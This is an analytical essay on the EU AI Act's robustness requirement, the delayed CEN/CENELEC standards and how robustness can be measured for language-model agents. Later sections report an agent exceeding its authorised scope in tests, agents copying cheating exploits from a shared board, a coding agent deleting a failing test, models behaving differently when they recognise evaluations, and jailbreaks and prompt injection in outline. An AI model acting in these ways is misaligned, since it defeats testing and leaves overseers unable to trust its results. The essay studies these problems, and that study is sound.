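Nolte and colleagues conclude that, in the AI Act, robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance. This reading is close to the ISO/IEC idea of robustness as a maintained level of performance. It fits most of Article 15 well, but not the fail-safe clause.

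The Act is less demanding for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to protect them with adequate cybersecurity but, as Nolte and colleagues note, does not require them to make the models robust. A company that builds software for deciding staff promotions on such a model must still ensure that the finished system meets Article 15, even though it did not train the model and may know little about how the provider tested it.

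### Which systems, and from when

Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those requirements were due to apply. How the robustness requirement applies now depends on the system.

| System | Source of the requirement | Applies from |
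| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion software, a use listed in Annex III | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| Insulin pump, under medical device law | Article 15, though the Commission may limit it where medical law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot, under machinery law | Corresponding rules that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detector in a car, under vehicle law | Corresponding rules in vehicle law | "In due course" |

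Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to cars or, since the amendment, to machinery. Regulators in those fields are supposed to write similar requirements into their own laws. This may suit robots and cars better, because sector rules already cover braking distances and similar hazards. It also means a carmaker cannot yet learn from the AI Act what EU law will require of its detector.

The amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, but the pump's dosing network qualifies whatever purpose the provider states, because its failure would endanger the patient. A feature that only reminds patients to order new sensors would probably not qualify, because it is a convenience.

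Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of its promotion software before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a company that redesigned its software to cope better with incomplete records would then have to meet all the new requirements. The European Parliament and Council do not address retraining in their explanation of the rule, so it is unclear whether a network with the same structure but newly learned values would count as a changed design.

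### The missing standard

Harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity, are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a tester can check. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to produce such standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision.

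Robustness is the seventh of ten topics in the new request. The standards must contain detailed technical specifications and, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". A sentence such as "the provider shall ensure adequate robustness" would not meet this requirement, because two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a pump complied.

The Commission also allows a harmonised standard to build on an ISO or IEC standard only if the definitions and aims are consistent with the Act. It has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because that standard's concept of risk is different. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness might face a similar objection. If the drafters adopted it unchanged, they would have to cover fail-safe plans separately.

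CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, under the draft number prEN 18229-2. Accuracy later got its own part, Part 4, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standardisation. Robustness became Part 5. DIN's project list entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on Part 5 and lists no draft.

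DIN also lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with an English draft dated January 2027, but the summary below that title is about transparency. The most likely explanation is that Part 2 kept its old title when its original subject moved to Parts 4 and 5.

So the separate project on robustness began eleven months after the standard was due. The drafters could reuse text written for Part 2, but they have apparently been short of people. An undated appeal, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, described the group as "urgently looking for experts" on robustness and accuracy.

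Earlier drafts also had problems of substance. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act in February 2025, and the European Commission reported that the main problems included how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission's checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether it sets requirements for the product instead of for the company's competence or resources. A robustness standard that only required companies to hire qualified testers would fail the last check.

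The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards fall short. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gap.

### What a provider is told to do meanwhile

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a guide to the robustness requirement. The guide isn't legally binding, and it came from a pilot project in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with authorities and advisers. Under the guide, the provider makes most of the decisions, including what the system should be robust to, which metrics to use, and what thresholds to set. The provider then plans and runs experiments, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough.

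One of the two running examples in AESIA's guide is promotion software. Its design team picks four properties and sets a threshold for each. The four include sensitivity (how far the output may vary when the input changes) and relevance (how strongly each input affects the output). The team tests the software on data it kept out of training. The guide suggests no figures for the thresholds, so one company might let a candidate's rank move by two places when a date is missing, and another might allow 20.

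The other example is software that flags false crime reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each (ten words in a 200-word report), and studies how the software's answers vary. This would reveal software that reacts to a single keyword. But a random change can also alter a report's meaning, for instance by removing "not", so a different answer may be right. AESIA calls classifying a true report as false especially serious, but the test as described sets no stricter limit for that error.

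Two pieces of advice make a test easier to pass than it should be. AESIA allows developers to settle some thresholds during development, based on the data. It also tells a provider whose results are insufficient to go back and improve the system, but the options include rethinking the experiments and correcting the analysis. Suppose an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing any one experiment by luck. A provider that ran ten independent experiments and kept the best would have a chance of

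1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of recording a pass. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 guards against some of this by having developers fix and justify the threshold before the assessment.

The guide also treats computing speed as part of robustness, unlike the ISO/IEC definition. The promotion software's developers measure how long each evaluation takes, because a late score could harm someone's place in the ranking.

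AESIA is more helpful on what should happen after a system goes into use. The provider documents a minimum value for each metric and gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, a way to monitor it. If the system can no longer guarantee the minimum, it should alert a person or allow an interruption or shutdown. If nobody responds within a period the provider has established as safe, the system should switch itself off. That period would be minutes for an insulin pump but could be weeks for promotion software. For the pump, the provider would also have to work out what the patient receives after the shutdown.

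AESIA proposes that the software list every employee whose record contains less information than average, so that someone can fill the gaps. This protects people from being ranked low because a file is missing. But the list could easily include half the workforce, and a personnel department that receives hundreds of alerts may stop reading them. It would be more practical to list only employees whose records fall below a fixed minimum, such as two annual reviews.

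To deal with feedback loops, the guide has police officers record the correct label when the software wrongly labels a report true or false, so that later versions can learn from the correction. This helps only if officers investigate some of the reports the software marked as false. Checking a random sample of them would show how many genuine reports it rejects.

### Who should set the threshold?

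A single threshold in a general standard would suit very few systems, although it would be simple to apply. Suppose the standard allowed a system to lose two percentage points of accuracy under difficult conditions. For software that assesses employees for promotion and is right 90% of the time, a drop to 88% might be tolerable. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If two more in every hundred were dangerous, the patient would receive almost six extra dangerous doses a day.

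The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, prefers a small number of general requirements that are still clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* calls this combination "hardly feasible". The paper argues that the Commission's formal request is more realistic, because under it drafters may write specifications for particular uses and are expected to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

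The paper proposes standards in layers. A general standard would set common terms, principles and minimum evidence. Standards for each field would list the perturbations that matter there, trace their causes through the system's development and suggest remedies. For insulin pumps, the list might include a loose sensor, a fever and night-time exercise. The standards organisations would also maintain a public repository of test methods, benchmarks and providers' experiences, so that useful methods could circulate before the next revision.

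This would make it harder for a company to choose only the tests it expects to pass. It would also give a small company a starting point that it could not afford to develop alone. The main practical objection is that it requires far more documents from organisations that have not yet finished the general one. The repository would only be informative, so a company that used a method from it would gain no presumption of conformity. Companies also have an interest in contributing lenient methods, so somebody independent would have to review the entries.

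In the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council say that the Commission should request documents that combine the AI standards with the standards for particular products. But these documents are to build on the harmonised AI standards, so the delay to Part 5 could delay them too.

Letting the provider set the threshold has an advantage, because the provider knows the system best. But it also knows what a stricter threshold would cost and would have to pay for it, while most of the risk falls on other people. This conflict is especially sharp for promotion software because, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies. The maker of promotion software would therefore set the threshold, run the test and judge its own compliance. A national authority could later disagree, and a court might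 have to decide what "appropriate" means, but the software may already have ranked thousands of people by then.

The most workable division is probably for each level to decide what it has the knowledge to decide. A general standard can require every provider to fix thresholds before testing, justify them and report results for each condition. A standard for insulin pumps can set the largest tolerable dosing error, because that depends on the human body and is the same for every manufacturer. The provider can then derive a limit for its own network, which depends on how well the rest of the pump catches mistakes. Promotion software is harder because no measurement shows how many unfair rankings are tolerable, so setting the limit is a political judgement and it matters who makes it.

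### Who writes the standards

Much of that judgement currently falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Seven European Commission officials observe its work but cannot vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard that does not satisfy the Act, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content. A tolerance threshold is technical content, even though choosing one also means deciding how much risk patients or employees have to accept.

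In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations published, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

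The Commission replied that, according to a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its members. It added that industry's central role was reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. The survey answers the complaint only in part, because some of the independent experts may be consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount does not show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission itself can see only which national standards body appointed each expert.

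Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that measures with such a large role in applying EU law should be developed transparently, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The Ombudsman published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the standards bodies follow their own rules.

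When outsiders can see a standard matters as much as how much they can see. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission takes this to cover only standards it has already cited in the Official Journal. It says that before citation it has to refuse requests for working documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but they do not yet have a draft of Part 5.

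## Does the definition fit general-purpose models and agents?

A tester can judge whether an insulin pump has maintained its level of performance because the pump has one task. A general-purpose language model might translate a contract, plan a holiday and correct a tax return. ISO/IEC 22989 describes performance as what the developers intended, but the developers of such a model intended it for almost anything people might ask, so a tester has no particular task to measure.

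Averaging over many tasks doesn't settle whether a model has maintained its performance, because the average depends on the mix of requests, which differs from customer to customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update raises a model's translation score from 95% to 97% and lowers its score on legal questions from 70% to 60%. If both kinds of request are equally common, the average falls from 82.5% to 78.5%. If nine requests in ten are translations, the average rises from 92.5% to 93.3%.

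The intended domain is just as hard to state. If it includes anything people might type, no input lies outside it, and the distinction between in-domain and out-of-distribution robustness disappears.

Agents add a further complication because they create some of the difficult conditions they face. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act, for example by searching the web or changing database records, usually over many steps. Its earlier actions determine much of what it encounters later. If an airline's customer service agent opens the wrong booking, it then reads the wrong fare rules.

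The airline can at least narrow the task. If it uses the model only for refunds and booking changes, it can define performance as the share of those requests that the agent resolves correctly.

### Task performance and safe conduct

The airline also needs its agent to refuse some requests, such as a stranger's attempt to change somebody else's flight. Refusing them is part of safe conduct, which means staying within the limits that protect people, whatever the task. A change in conditions can affect task performance without affecting safe conduct, or the reverse, as in this invented example.

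| Condition | Proper requests resolved | Improper requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 90% | 99% |
| Caller claims to be a manager at the airline | 90% | 70% |
| Booking database is down | 5% | 99% |

If the metric is task performance and the tolerance threshold is five points, the agent is robust to false managers but not to the outage. Yet the false managers are more dangerous to passengers because they succeed three times in ten, while the outage makes passengers wait but doesn't put their bookings at risk.

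An agent that refused everybody would score 0% and 100% in all three conditions, making it perfectly robust on both measures. Developers therefore have to count needless refusals too. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones.

Developers sometimes use "robustness" to mean only safe conduct. The "Robustness" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection. Jailbreaks are inputs that people write to get a model to break its rules. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. A model could resist both and still lack robustness in the ISO/IEC sense, for example if it translated badly whenever a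 user made typing errors.

Some misconduct appears only when a model cannot complete its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A success rate could not have shown this difference on the impossible tasks, because an agent fails them whether or not it respects its limits.

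### Measuring agents on four dimensions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several of these properties separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use "reliability" as an umbrella term for four dimensions, which is broader than consistent behaviour over a stated time. Their use of "safety" is narrower than TR 24028's and refers to limits on how bad an agent's violations are.

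The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and all three companies have released stronger ones since. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

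| Dimension | What the researchers did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low consistency of outcomes in every model |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats | Little loss from tool failures and formats in most models, but large differences between models on rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence closer to actual success rates in recent models, but mixed progress in telling successes from failures |
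| Safety | Had a language model look for rule violations and grade their severity | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common kind |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

#### Repeated runs

For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, the consistency of its outcomes is

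C = (2p − 1)²

and the score for a benchmark is the average over all tasks. Imagine two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs. The first solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and scores 1. The second solves every task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. An airline could route the first agent's 40 hopeless tasks to its staff, but it could not do that with the second, because any task might fail.

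The measure gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, so it means little without the agent's accuracy. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with equal probability, would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero, because five results can't split evenly between success and failure.

Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. The results still varied, for reasons such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving the same task.

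#### Rewording and tool failures

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under a perturbation by accuracy in normal conditions, capping the result at 1. They found it counterintuitive that agents handled real technical failures but had trouble when a request such as "cancel my subscription" was reworded as "end my plan".

A likely explanation is that an agent can retry a failed tool call. If a task needs ten tool calls and each fails one time in five, all ten would succeed on the first attempt in only 11% of tasks. With up to three attempts per call, all ten would succeed in 92% of tasks. A misunderstood request produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to try again.

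Retrying can also be dangerous. If a payment system sends a refund but times out before confirming it, an agent that tries again pays the customer twice. The agent would still pass a test that checked only whether the customer had received the refund.

Like the drop in a pedestrian detector's score, the ratio doesn't reflect the starting level, so an agent that falls from 80% to 76% gets the same 0.95 as one that falls from 40% to 38%. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rewordings, and any that changed the meaning of a request would have lowered the score unfairly. On τ-bench, each of the 26 tasks is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

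#### Confidence and severity

Predictability matters because an agent can hand doubtful cases to a person. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 requests wrong and the staff have time to check 20. If the agent reports 90% confidence every time, its confidence matches its success rate exactly, but the staff can only pick at random and will find two of the ten mistakes on average. To find more, they need the agent to report lower confidence on its mistakes than on its successes. Recent models did not noticeably improve at this on the GAIA benchmark and sometimes got worse.

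The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99. So does an agent that exposes a passenger's data in 1% of them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average precisely so that other scores cannot hide rare disasters, but their own formula can hide them too. The airline would do better to set a separate limit for each grade of severity.

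#### Long tasks

Small losses can add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes about 37%. Because a drop of less than one point per step can lower the completion rate by more than 50 points, a tolerance threshold has to be set for the whole task.

This calculation assumes that an agent never notices and repairs its mistakes. Good agents often do, which may be why Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks. Costs were less predictable on hard tasks, since several models took many more actions on them. But GAIA's three levels sort tasks by complexity, so they give little evidence about work that lasts for days.

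### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

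The two setups differ in the harness, the software around the model. A harness determines which tools a model can reach and what it remembers between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap, scoring 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It also cost less to run, at $19,000 against $26,000. The Next Web notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, which was higher than its score on the standard one with reasoning at its maximum.

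Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is robust to a change of harness depends on which harness is the baseline. It scores 29.7 points lower with the standard harness than with the adapted one, so it fails any sensible threshold if the adapted harness is the baseline and passes if the standard one is. Dry weather is an obvious baseline for a pedestrian detector, but a general-purpose model has no obvious baseline.

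OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model, whereas ARC Prize deliberately uses a generic one. ARC Prize keeps its harness simple to expose models' shortcomings and make comparisons fairer. A researcher comparing models wants the same harness for all of them, while an airline wants results from the harness it will use. If the airline builds its own, it can't tell from either published figure how well the model will perform.

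The games also have fixed rules and a clear goal, which customers' requests often lack. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. This is one writer's judgement, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

### Other agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so an agent's conditions include what its teammates do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that apparently spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. One OpenAI agent's written reasoning shows it using exploits that other agents had suggested. The foundation says it is "not yet clear" how strongly the behaviour spread. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways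 to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. We can therefore infer little from the incident about agents that rarely cheat when they work alone.

If such agents do copy one another, testing them one at a time will understate the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten agents has a 1% chance of cheating on its own. If they worked separately, an average of 0.1 agents would cheat. If they all see the first accepted cheat and half of the others copy it, the average rises about fivefold, to 0.5.

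The problem might never show up as a drop in task performance. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and the checking software accepts the result, the agent's success rate goes up.

### When a model recognises a test

Using test results to predict how a system will behave in later use assumes that it would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. A language model may detect clues that a scenario is artificial, such as an implausible company name, and respond differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

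Let *a* be the share of test cases that a model recognises, *r*₁ its rate of violations when it recognises a test, and *r*₂ its rate when it does not. Testers then observe

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose testers observe violations in 0.5% of tests. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its violation rate in the rest is 2.5%. If it recognises 98% of them, that rate is 25%. Because the observed rate is 0.5% in both situations, running ten times as many tests would measure it more precisely but bring the testers no closer to the rate in real use, which is the one they need.

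A test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats a test scenario as a game might approve a refund that it would refuse a real customer. However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

Estimating *a* is difficult. OpenAI tracks "verbalized metagaming", meaning passages in a model's written reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward it. Counting these passages misses any recognition the model does not write down. Developers can also make tests resemble real work. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. This should lower *a*, although it covers only the kinds of work OpenAI's own staff do.

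### How developers' safety cases use such evidence

In a note of 9 September 2026 on the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring. The same caution applies to the 0% rate for exceeding the authorised target.

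If tests of behaviour are weak evidence, a safety case can rely more on barriers that work however the model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, takes this approach. During research, the company confines models to isolated computing environments. When its staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. On public release, the company adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

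Engineers can test some of these barriers directly. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A tester can time the halt without having to predict how the model would behave if nothing suggested it was being watched. The harm possible in 35 seconds depends on what the model can reach. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more actions, which might be harmless in an isolated environment but serious with access to a bank's payment system.

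Isolation is much less useful after release. The airline's agent needs access to bookings and payments to do its work, so the argument for its safety has to depend more on its behaviour, on limits such as a maximum refund, and on monitoring.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A model in training also keeps changing, so its test results go out of date faster than an aircraft's. OpenAI's guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents, but while these can reveal new dangers,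 they cannot make old test results valid again.

### A narrower use or a new definition?

One response is that the definition works if people state a narrower use. The airline can fill in the four entries of Freiesleben and Grote's specification. It might require its agent to resolve at least 85% of refund requests correctly, in English, with a named harness, no other agents present, and any tool failing up to a fifth of the time. On this view, GPT-6.2 Astra with two harnesses is two systems that need separate tests. The τ-bench results support this response because they show that researchers can measure maintained performance on a limited set of airline tasks.

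The airline can also set its threshold based on how it uses the agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

But a stated use does not control what people type. A passenger may ask the refund agent whether she can fly with a blood clot, and the agent can give a fluent but wrong answer. A pedestrian detector never receives questions outside its job. The model's developer sells to thousands of companies and cannot write a specification for each. Article 55 of the AI Act does not require the developer to make the model robust, so a company that builds on the model has to repeat its own tests whenever the developer changes it.

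The other response is to replace the definition with a profile of several properties. Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to measure how predictably, consistently, robustly and safely an agent behaves, as well as how often it succeeds. They present these four dimensions as a working method of measurement, not a formal redefinition of reliability. Robustness in the profile is still a ratio of two performance figures, so the proposal keeps the ISO/IEC idea and adds to it. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not share.

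Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make such profiles unnecessary only at perfect accuracy, because a model that always succeeds is also consistent, and that agents are far from this on realistic tasks. Even perfect accuracy in one set of conditions does not guarantee it in others. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but the same model lost almost 30 points on another harness.

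A narrower stated use seems sufficient for task performance wherever one company controls the task, the tools and the harness. It is the wrong approach for safe conduct, because the most important requests are often ones nobody intended the agent to receive. The airline's agent has to follow the rule against giving strangers a passenger's details even when someone poses as a manager, a web page contains a hidden instruction, or another agent on its team has already broken the rule. The airline therefore needs a separate limit on how often the agent may disclose such details, and that limit has to apply even when a request has nothing to do with refunds.
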